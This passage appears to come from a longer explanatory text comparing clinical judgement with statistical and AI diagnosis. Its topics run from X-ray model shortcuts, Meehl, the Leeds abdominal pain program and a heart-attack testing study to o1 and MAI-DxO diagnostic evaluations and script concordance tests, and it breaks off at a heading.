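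Finding such differences requires separate results for each group, preferably within one hospital. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from several hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had significantly different AUCs for different races, but none did within either hospital. In the pooled data, one model for collapsed lungs gave false alarms on 34% of unaffected X-rays from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients. But all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so some of that gap may come from differences between hospitals. Chance alone also produces gaps between groups when they are small.

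Developers can also remove a suspect input, or build a comparison model without it, as Kamran and colleagues did with clinicians' orders. If accuracy falls sharply, the model depended on that input. This is easy when the inputs are named items in a table, but much harder with something like race in an X-ray, because there is no single item to delete.

Past records may not reflect how data arrive on a working ward. Running a model on new patients without showing clinicians its output, as EchoNext's developers did, tests how it performs with the information available at the time. It also prevents the output from changing what clinicians order and record. The hospitals in the Epic study could not test both versions this way because their staff relied on the alerts.

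### Heat maps and missing images

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's score. It can expose a shortcut in a specific part of the image, such as the biopsy clips and skin markers that Mirai's image encoder picks up. But a patch of colour over the heart does not show whether the model responded to the heart's size or to a texture associated with age or race. A heat map helps even less when the information is spread across the whole image. Gichoya and colleagues found no region that consistently accounted for race recognition. When they covered the areas that heat maps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

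A stronger test is to change the image and check whether the answer changes. This has become more important with vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave five of these models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They then asked the same question about another patient's X-ray, for which the right answer was the opposite. A model that read the images perfectly would change every correct answer. Three of the models changed only about half of their correct answers. A fourth, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to everything, and the fifth changed its answers about as often when the right answer stayed the same.

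A language model that received only the questions scored 55%, better than two of the five models that had the images. It scored 92% on a set of questions where the finding was always present, because it usually answered yes. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Leading commercial models had a similar problem to the ones above, which anyone can download. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from standard tests but asked the questions as if the images were still there. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a large chest X-ray test. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10%. A high score on such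 a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray, although these results don't mean that models ignore images when they have them.

The models' written explanations were no better a safeguard than a heat map. Without an image, the models described details that did not exist, and the researchers could not distinguish these descriptions from those of real images. The safe response is to say that the image is missing. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 3.4% on 175 image questions without the images because it often refused to answer, while other models scored well above chance. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose images they had not supplied, its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a confident diagnosis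 of skin cancer.

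## Statistical prediction against clinical judgement: testing for heart attacks

Epic's first sepsis model was a weighted sum of items in a patient's record. Researchers have compared simple formulas like this with expert judgement since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. Most of these comparisons gave the formula and the expert the same information and used cases with a known outcome. Neither condition holds in an emergency department, where the doctor sees things that the record leaves out and nobody learns what a test would have shown in an untested patient. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, tried to address both problems in their study of how doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack.

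### Meehl and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula predicts better when both have the same facts about a person and there are only a few possible outcomes. He called a prediction clinical if an expert made it informally, in their head, and statistical if it came from a fixed rule based on what had happened in similar past cases.

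*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study that Meehl found. The sociologist Ernest Burgess picked 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for every favourable one. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists did no better overall than this score, even though they could answer "uncertain", an option that Burgess's method did not include.

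The best-known objection to statistical prediction is Meehl's own. If a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but we learn that the professor has just broken a leg, we should ignore the table, because it doesn't account for injuries. Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such exceptions. But they can also mistake an ordinary case for an exception, so he wanted someone to count how often clinicians were right when they overruled the formula. If they were right less often than the formula, he thought they should stop overruling it.

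*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, formulas did better in 63 studies, 65 found little difference, and clinicians did better in eight. The only consistent feature of those eight was that the clinicians had more data than the formula, as we would expect from the broken leg example. But more information did not always help clinicians, since the formulas' lead was larger when the information included an interview. In a later meta-analysis of 48 comparisons, which Recht also covers, formulas did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

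Recht argues that this result is true almost by definition. Suppose 30% of a group of people with identical records will relapse. If the penalty for a prediction p is its squared distance from the outcome (1 for relapse, 0 for none), the average penalty is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is smallest when p is 0.3. The best prediction is therefore the group's relapse rate, and counting past cases is a good way to estimate it. A clinician with the same record can at best match that prediction. Clinicians can do better than the formula only if they have information it lacks, or if it was built on too few cases or on patients who no longer resemble today's.

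### The abdominal pain program in Leeds

Around 1970, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds built one of the first diagnostic programs that doctors used in practice. They chose sudden abdominal pain because it is common, seven categories cover more than 95% of cases, and an operation usually reveals the diagnosis. One of the seven, non-specific pain, mostly means pain that goes away without anyone finding a cause.

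The program used Bayes' rule, which combines how common a disease is with how often it produces each of the patient's findings. For each disease D on the list:

weight of D = P(D) × P(finding 1 | D) × P(finding 2 | D) × …

probability of D = weight of D ÷ sum of the weights of all the diseases

Here P(D) is the share of patients who have the disease, and P(finding | D) is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding. Multiplying the probabilities of the findings assumes that the findings are independent, so that among people with the same disease, having one doesn't change the chance of having another. Statisticians call the method naive Bayes because this assumption is seldom true.

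In Leeds, 28% of the patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain. Suppose, for illustration, that pain moves to the lower right in 50% of patients with appendicitis and 10% of those with non-specific pain, and that 70% of the first group and 40% of the second lose their appetite. For a patient with both findings, the weight of appendicitis is 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.098, and the weight of non-specific pain is 0.49 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0196. If we ignore the other diseases, the probability of appendicitis is 0.098 ÷ (0.098 + 0.0196), or 83%.

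If we add nausea, with the same 70% and 40%, the formula raises the probability to 90%. But if nearly everyone who loses their appetite also feels sick, nausea adds almost no information and the probability should stay close to 83%. Naive Bayes counts such evidence twice, which makes its probabilities too extreme, although it often still ranks the right disease first.

De Dombal's group took the probabilities for its program from real patients. Hasman reports in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the program did much worse when the group used clinicians' estimates instead. The doctors knew which findings to look for but were poor at judging how often each occurred.

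The trial the group published in 1972 covered 304 emergency patients. A registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, took each patient's history and examined them, and the program worked from those findings. The doctors treating the patient did not see its answer. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, the most senior doctor on each case in 79.6%, the registrars in 77.0% and the most junior doctors in 72.2%. The senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer, so the comparison, if anything, favoured them. The program was also marked wrong for eight patients whose conditions were not on its list.

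The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior doctors identified 75. Surgeons operated on more than 20 patients who turned out not to need surgery, whereas following the program would have led to six such operations.

The doctors also improved during the trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks report that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards its old level after the trial ended. They suggest that constant feedback and the discipline of recording findings for the computer may have helped. In a later study of 16,737 patients in British hospitals, accuracy rose from 45% to 65% after the program was introduced, but some of that gain may have come from the forms used to record findings rather than from the program's predictions.

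### Why the program did not spread

The program's probabilities were specific to Leeds. At a hospital where family doctors send more patients with minor complaints, appendicitis might account for 10% of cases and non-specific pain for 67%. The patient in the example would then have a 57% chance of appendicitis instead of 83%. Hasman adds that doctors elsewhere used some terms differently, which also changes the other probabilities and could make the advice dangerous.

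Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain, which was probably too sweeping. CLRC, a machine learning centre at Royal Holloway in London, later worked with an Edinburgh hospital on data from 6,387 patients. Its simple Bayes program scored 74%, close to the consultants' 76% and well above the registrars' 65%. This fits the view that the method can work if the probabilities suit the hospital, although in Leeds the program had beaten senior doctors by 12 points.

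Even the desktop version of the program took five minutes per patient, too long for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. The program also covered only one complaint, and attempts to add gynaecological disorders and indigestion reduced its accuracy. *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant*, which describes a program for the whole of internal medicine, notes that nobody had successfully adapted a narrow program for general use.

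Doctors also have to feel unsure before they ask for help, and few who are very confident in a diagnosis would spend five minutes checking it. Hasman cites an experiment in which junior emergency doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time.

### The decision to test for a blocked artery

Mullainathan and Obermeyer define a heart attack as a new blockage in an artery that supplies the heart. An ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, can raise or lower suspicion, but neither can confirm a blockage. Confirming one requires catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. The cardiologist can open a blockage during the same procedure with a metal tube called a stent. Some patients first have a stress test, which checks how the heart copes with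 exercise or a drug that has a similar effect. Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke, so doctors cannot offer it to everyone with an upset stomach, even though a heart attack can feel like one.

The study, published in a journal in 2022, used data from 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. It excluded people aged 80 or over and those with a known poor prognosis, who might not benefit from invasive treatment. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation after 2.9% of visits. Of the patients tested, 14.6% then had a stent or bypass surgery, a share the researchers call the yield of testing.

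They trained a model to predict the yield from 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, including past diagnoses, earlier laboratory results and the main symptom the nurse recorded. The model combines many small decision trees with a weighted sum. They kept a quarter of the patients out of training and report the main results for them.

### Patients with no answer to learn from

The model's labels exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. It affects training, because untested patients may differ from tested ones in ways the record does not show. It also affects any comparison with doctors. If the model rates an untested patient as high-risk, the doctor either missed something or saw a good reason not to test, and there is no test result to show which.

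Doctors used information that the model lacked, and used it well. Taken at face value, the model's predictions imply that doctors missed 2,738 positive tests among the high-risk patients they did not test, ten times the 266 positive tests in the same data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this implausible. For patients with an ECG on file, they trained a second model that could also use the ECG. This model predicted a lower risk for 97.5% of them, and for all of the highest-risk patients who had gone untested.

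The researchers therefore use the model only to sort patients into groups and then look at what happened to each group. Errors in the model would make the groups less useful, but they would not change which patients had heart attacks.

### Too many tests and too few

Over-testing is easier to establish than under-testing, because every patient involved has a test result. The table divides the tested patients into fifths by predicted risk. The last column applies the same cut-offs to all visits, whether or not the patient was tested.

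| Predicted risk | Yield of testing | Cost per year of life gained | Share of visits tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,000 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $319,000 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,000 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,000 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,000 | 38.3% |

In the lowest fifth, about 350 tests led to roughly four treatments. At a common American limit of $150,000 per year of life, 62% of all the tests were not worth their cost. The average test cost about $90,000 per year of life, which is below that limit, so looking only at the average would have missed the problem. The calculation counts a test as useful only if it leads to a stent or surgery, so it leaves out the value of reassurance or of sending a patient home sooner.

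For the untested patients, the researchers counted late diagnoses of a blockage or heart damage, dangerous heart rhythms, and deaths in the 30 days after the visit. Guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such events is above 2%. The risk among all untested patients was 1.1%, so doctors were right not to test most of them. But it was 15.6% in the highest of ten risk bands and 6.8% in the next. Both bands are small. In the data kept out of training, the highest had at most about 90 visits and the next at most about 450.

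A doctor might have recognised the danger but decided that the patient was too frail for a stent. The doctor would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap, harmless and useful for choosing drugs. So the researchers looked at high-risk patients who had neither the main tests nor an ECG. These patients had an event rate of 4.3%, compared with 7.5% for all untested patients in the same risk band. The lower rate suggests that doctors had spotted some of the danger, but it is still more than twice the guideline's limit.

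The count includes deaths from any cause, which weakens this evidence. A model that picks out people with bad hearts will also pick out people who are ill in other ways and may die of something a stent would not prevent, such as pneumonia.

### Comparing shifts

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences in testing rates between shifts to find out whether testing would have helped. The staff who first assess patients change several times a day, and the researchers suppose that a test is more likely if a nurse notices that a patient is sweating and tells the doctor. Patients do not choose their shift. After allowing for the hour, day and season, those who arrived on high-testing and low-testing shifts were very similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease.

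On average, patients seen on high-testing shifts did not live longer. But among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the one-year death rate was 2.6 percentage points, or about a third, lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest.

An effect this large is hard to believe. By the paper's widest estimate of the gap between shifts, the lowest-testing quarter tested 5.8% of these patients and the highest-testing quarter 32.3%. On those figures, every ten extra tests prevented about one death. But ten tests lead to about four treatments, and the researchers assume elsewhere that a stent reduces the harm of a blockage by a quarter. At that rate, four treatments would prevent one death only if nearly all four patients would have died without them.

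Chance may have inflated the estimate, since the margin of error on the key figure extends almost to zero. The teams that tested more may also have been more alert in other ways. The researchers reply that better care in general should have helped low-risk patients too, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because the sickest patients have the most to gain from an alert team. The comparison supports the claim that doctors test too few high-risk patients, but it is a poor guide to how many lives more testing would save.

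The study's own estimates of the missing tests are just as uncertain, ranging from 16% to nearly 100% of the number doctors already do. The researchers repeated the simpler parts of the analysis on 4.4 million visits by patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. They judged 53% of tests wasteful and estimated that the missing tests equalled at least 18% of the current number. The insurance records lacked ECGs, troponin results and arrival times, so the researchers could not check frailty or shifts.

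If doctors make both mistakes, paying them to test less could backfire. Low-testing shifts cut tests by 87% for the lowest-risk patients, but also by 82% for the highest-risk ones.

### What the doctors seem to overlook

The researchers next asked how complicated a formula has to be to imitate the doctors. They fitted weighted sums with increasing numbers of variables to the test results. The sum that best predicted whom the doctors tested had 49 variables, and the one that best predicted the results of the tests had 224. The extra variables helped to predict a blockage but not the doctors' choices. For the most part, the doctors gave sensible weight to the 49 variables and neglected many others that are weak individually but informative together. In 1989, Meehl and two colleagues had suggested the opposite, that simple formulas beat people's judgements because those judgements are too complicated.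 Computers can now fit far more complicated formulas, which may explain the difference.

Doctors also gave too much weight to symptoms in general and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than those without it. Doctors mainly overweighted nine symptoms that are more common in people with a blockage than in other patients, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. A doctor's illness script for a heart attack would contain these symptoms. A patient with a blockage and a less typical complaint, such as dizziness or nausea, was more likely to go without a test.

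More experienced doctors ordered fewer tests and matched them better to patients' risk. This is only a correlation, but it differs from the older psychology studies, where clinicians' experience made no measurable difference to how far the formulas outperformed them.

Guidelines, as well as misjudgement, may explain the focus on chest pain. Mark (2021) attributes much of the variation in hospital admissions for chest pain to guidelines that told doctors to arrange heart testing before discharge or within 72 hours of it. A doctor who followed them would over-test patients with chest pain even if they estimated those patients' risk accurately. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that financial incentives alone cannot produce under-testing. Guidelines that draw attention to one symptom might produce both over-testing and under-testing, although they would not explain why high-risk patients without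 chest pain often had no ECG.

### Giving doctors the prediction

No doctor saw the study's predictions. NBER, an American economics research organisation, describes plans for a randomised trial called HeartSpot, which would measure whether using an existing prediction model in emergency care improves testing decisions and patients' health.

An accurate prognostic score may have little effect on treatment. In MARS-ED, a randomised trial at a hospital in Maastricht, some emergency doctors saw a machine-learning estimate of their patients' prognosis. The estimate had an AUC of 0.84, but according to ReachMD it changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients whose doctors saw it. The doctors received the score after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan, which may be why it rarely changed the plan.

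## Diagnosis from written records: a language model in a Boston emergency department

The Leeds program chose among seven causes of abdominal pain, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model predicted a single condition. A language model can name any disease described in its training text, and it can read doctors' and nurses' notes as written. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, with physicians on six kinds of task. In the task closest to practice, o1 read the records of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Until then, according to Smithsonian magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients in a new study*, AI had done well only on curated case studies.

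### Second opinions on 76 patients

The researchers chose patients at random from two weeks of emergency visits. The hospital had admitted all of them to a general medical ward or to intensive care. The fullest account of the method is in the preprint that Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues released in 2024, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They took each patient's record as it stood at three points:

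- **Triage**, when a nurse decides how soon a doctor should see the patient. The record contained the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis.
- **The emergency doctor's assessment**, which added the history, the physical examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's reasoning.
- **Admission**, which added the admitting team's notes, including their assessment and plan.

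At each point, o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified doctors, here specialists in internal medicine) read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians determined each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including later visits, and then scored every list from 0 to 5 without knowing its source. The table shows how often a list scored 4 or 5, meaning it contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

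| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. At admission, it led the better physician by only two patients. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission.

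The scoring involved a good deal of judgement, since the two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. They were also investigators on the study, so it matters whether they could tell which lists came from the AI. One answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. But the first grader correctly named the source of 15%, which suggests that more than nine in ten of this grader's guesses were right. Some lists were therefore recognisable, though probably too few to explain the whole gap at triage.

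### Why the lead was largest at triage

A triage note fits many diseases, and a list of possible diagnoses scores well if the right one is anywhere on it. This favours a reader who can think of many conditions. For example, if the five most likely diagnoses have probabilities of 25%, 15%, 10%, 8% and 7%, a reader who lists all five will include the right one 65% of the time, and a reader who lists only the first three will include it 50% of the time. If test results then change the probabilities to 70%, 6%, 2%, 1% and 1%, the two readers will score 80% and 78%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 2, although the second reader still thinks of only three diagnoses.

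Breadth of recall is a plausible strength of language models, which have trained on text from every specialty and do not share the limits of human working memory. But the study did not test this explanation, and there are others. By admission, the record included the treating doctors' assessment, so every reader could start from someone else's diagnosis. This would bring the scores closer together even if o1 were equally good at every stage. The first Epic sepsis model had the same problem, because its inputs revealed what doctors already suspected.

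The choice of physicians may also have mattered, because emergency doctors have more practice than internists at judging patients from very little information. Each physician also had to write more than 200 lists, which may have led them to keep the lists short.

### The other five experiments

The other experiments used written cases and an early version of the model, o1-preview. Most of the results for physicians came from earlier studies of the same cases.

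| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses for published case conferences | 143 | Right diagnosis on the list in 78.3% | Less accurate on a subset of 101 cases |
| Write out the reasoning in teaching cases | 20, each at four stages | Perfect score on 78 of 80 answers | Attending physicians 28 of 80, trainees 16 of 72 |
| Include the diagnoses that must not be missed | 18 of the teaching cases | Median of 92% included | No significant difference |
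| Choose the next steps in a patient's care | 5 | Median score 89% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 |
| Diagnose six "landmark" cases | 6 | Median score 97% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 (neither difference significant) |
| Estimate the probability of disease before and after a test | 5 | Similar to GPT-4, slightly better overall | Estimates from 553 clinicians varied much more |

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* case conferences, a doctor reasons through a case before learning the answer, which often comes from a biopsy or an autopsy. Since the 1950s, researchers have used these conferences to test diagnostic programs, including INTERNIST-I. The cases are hard and have definite answers, but the journal chooses them because they are unusual and instructive, and clinicians have already selected the relevant facts.

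Because the cases are published, a model may also have seen the answers during training. To check, Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its training data ended. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But judging from the percentages, only 34 of the 143 cases were from the later period, so the check could have missed a moderate effect of memorisation.

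The largest leads were in tasks where graders award points for what an answer includes. The scale for the teaching cases measures how well someone documents their reasoning, so a doctor who thinks clearly but writes tersely will lose points. Terse answers may also have lost points on the five cases about next steps, which graders marked against a list of items that experts had agreed on. But terseness would not explain why GPT-4, which also writes at length, scored only 42% on those cases.

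In two of the experiments, o1-preview had no clear advantage. An emergency doctor must first consider the conditions that could kill the patient soon, and o1-preview did not do this significantly better than attending physicians, trainees or GPT-4. On the landmark cases, which came from the trial by Goh and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for o1-preview's lead over physicians without GPT-4 ran from just below zero to 41 percentage points. Both experiments had too few cases to rule out a useful advantage.

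### Asking questions and ordering tests: Microsoft's MAI-DxO

In most of these tasks, the model received the facts and had to interpret them. A doctor also has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that makes these decisions one step at a time. *Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026.

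The researchers turned 304 of the journal's case conferences into simulated consultations. A physician or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. If the published case does not mention a test, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. In early trials it replied "not available", which revealed that the request was not leading towards the diagnosis. Another model marks the final diagnosis as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

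MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes a language model work like a panel of five doctors:

1. One role keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
2. Another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses.
3. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
4. A fourth proposes cheaper ways to get the same information.
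5. The last checks that the tests exist and that the reasoning is consistent.

After each round, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics and ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests. It got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model considered poisons available in the hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient's answer led to a test for toxic alcohols and the right diagnosis, at a cost of $795.

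ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports results from *Science* in which MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the cases from case conferences, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. The researchers also built consultations from 325 records of patients admitted through an emergency department. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these, and the physicians scored 46.8%.

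International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO's estimated testing costs were also lower in both sets of cases. In the earlier figures from the 2025 preprint, physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case, compared with about $2,400 for a version of MAI-DxO that got 80% of cases right. The estimates combine American list prices for tests with $300 for each visit. They leave out the risks and discomfort of a test and the wait for results.

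### Whether the contest was fair

In the 2025 version of the study, the 21 physicians got only 20% of cases right, and the conditions they worked under drew criticism. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they had no access to search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The researchers banned online searches because the published answers are easy to find. The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case because the researchers had asked them to complete as many as they could.

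The 2026 version partly addresses this criticism, because the physicians who scored 36.1% could consult reference materials. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) gives a range of 22% to 36% for physicians, and the lower figure is presumably for those who could not look things up. Reference materials seem to help a good deal, but they close less than a quarter of the gap with the AI.

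The absence of specialists is a more serious objection. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient rather than diagnose it alone. Nori and colleagues accept this, and ask whether the right comparison is one physician or a whole hospital team. The patients' own doctors supplied the answers to the published cases, so teams of specialists with enough time had already solved them. The study is better evidence about a generalist who has nobody to consult, such as one in a remote clinic, than about what medicine as a whole can do.

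The simulation probably favoured the AI in other ways too. Physicians had to type their questions into a chat window, and the gatekeeper replied in precise clinical language, whereas a real patient may be vague, frightened or mistaken. The gatekeeper also had access to the final diagnosis when it made up test results, so its replies could have contained hints. This is a smaller concern, because physicians who reviewed 508 of the replies found none that revealed the diagnosis.

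MAI-DxO's lead was 34 percentage points on the emergency records, compared with 47 on the case conferences. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) summarises a different study, by Ferber and colleagues, in which the AI's lead was smaller still. On emergency cases with only eight possible diagnoses, the AI scored 87.8% and physicians scored 78.1%. The studies used different models and rules, so the comparison is rough, but we would expect this pattern if the AI's main advantage is knowing about more diseases, because that knowledge helps less when there are few diseases to choose from.

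Much of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the language model inside it. In the preprint, the panel raised o3's accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.9%, which could be chance, but it cut the cost of testing from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. Yesil, a physician who works on medical AI, also attributes most of the performance to the underlying models, and calls such tools "sophisticated lookup engines". That phrase understates what the system does, because it chooses its own questions, as the hand sanitiser case shows. Yesil makes a stronger point that simulated files lack the noise and missing data of a real hospital.

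### From written cases to an emergency department

Clinicians wrote everything that o1 read in Boston. A nurse had decided which of the patient's remarks to note, and by the second stage a doctor had examined the patient and chosen the tests. The study therefore shows that o1 can interpret a good record, but it did not test whether o1 could produce one. A study by Tu and colleagues, also summarised in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, offers some evidence on whether a model could gather the information itself. In that study, a Google model interviewed actors playing patients, and its first diagnosis was right in 78% of 159 scenarios, compared with 66% for primary care physicians. However, the interviews took place by text chat, which was unfamiliar to the physicians, and actors following a script are easier to interview than most patients.

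The two Boston physicians were also at a disadvantage because they read only text. Brodeur and colleagues note that clinicians routinely use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. An emergency doctor at the bedside might have done better than either physician did from the notes.

All the Boston patients were ill enough to need a hospital bed. Most people who visit an emergency department go home, and the doctor has to recognise who safely can. A model that suggests a serious disease for nearly everyone could score well on admitted patients but lead to many needless tests for the others. The case conferences have the same limitation, since none of their patients turned out to be healthy. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms.

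The final diagnosis is also often not the most urgent matter. A patient with dangerously low blood pressure needs treatment before anyone knows the cause. Brodeur and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept because emergency doctors mainly decide who needs help first, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next. A model that is good at naming diseases may not be good at these decisions. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI product for the public, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. In their own test, OpenEvidence, the platform for clinicians that also offers EchoNext, tended to err towards caution.

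Good scores on medical knowledge are also an unreliable guide to safety. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes testing 31 language models on 100 real requests for specialist advice from primary care doctors. The models made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's safety was only moderately related to its scores on other medical tests. Models can also handle uncertainty poorly when new facts conflict with earlier ones.

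Nobody treating the Boston patients saw o1's lists, so the study cannot show whether doctors would have acted on them or whether doing so would have helped. The preprint called the model's abilities "superhuman", a word missing from the journal version's title. Both versions call for trials in which clinicians use such models while caring for patients.

### Newer models

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December. Brodeur and colleagues submitted their paper in June 2025, and by the time it appeared almost 11 months later, OpenAI had replaced o1 with newer models. On 70 case conferences, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. Later models have probably improved on o1's results, but improvement on written cases may not carry over to the decisions that the study left out.

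Other research has the same delay. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight comparisons between physicians and AI. Four were published in 2026, but all eight used models from before that year. The *Science* study of MAI-DxO is more up to date. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that MAI-DxO got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, though still in simulated consultations. Yesil reports that trials in real care are starting at the Mayo Clinic and at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose records o1 read.

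## Revising a judgement when new facts arrive: the script concordance test

The graders in the Boston study checked whether the right diagnosis was on o1's lists, but not how well o1 had used the new facts at each stage. A doctor has to judge how much each new fact matters, and many do not matter at all. Medical schools have long used the script concordance test to measure this skill. Its name comes from illness scripts, doctors' mental pictures of diseases.

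### How the test works

Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new fact. For example, a 60-year-old man has had chest pain for an hour, and the doctor suspects a heart attack. The doctor then learns that the pain gets sharper when the man breathes in. The test-taker rates how this changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes this as a test of one step in clinical reasoning, the interpretation of data. The test does not measure whether someone would have thought of the hypothesis or asked about the pain.

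Good doctors can disagree about such a question, so there is no single right answer. A panel of experts answers first, and each answer then earns credit according to how many of them chose it:

credit = experts who chose this answer ÷ experts who chose the commonest answer

Suppose ten experts, the panel size in *Script Concordance Test in Pharmacology*, answer the question about chest pain like this:

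| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who chose it | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The final score is the average credit over all the questions, usually given as a percentage, not the share of questions that someone got right. An eleventh expert whose answers followed the same distribution as the panel's would choose −1 only half the time and average 68% on this question.

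The score measures agreement with experts, as *Pain Management in Older Adults* notes of its own panel of 13 geriatricians, so a model that judged the evidence better than the panel would lose marks. The five-point scale can also be misunderstood. According to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, Lineberry and colleagues recommend three points instead. In the example, seven of the ten experts thought a heart attack less likely, so an answer of −2, which earns 0.4 on the five-point scale, would earn full credit on a three-point scale.

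Critics have also asked whether people can score well by guessing. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) simulated random answers to three such tests. The random answers scored two standard deviations below the average real candidate, so guessing is a poor strategy.

### How ten models scored

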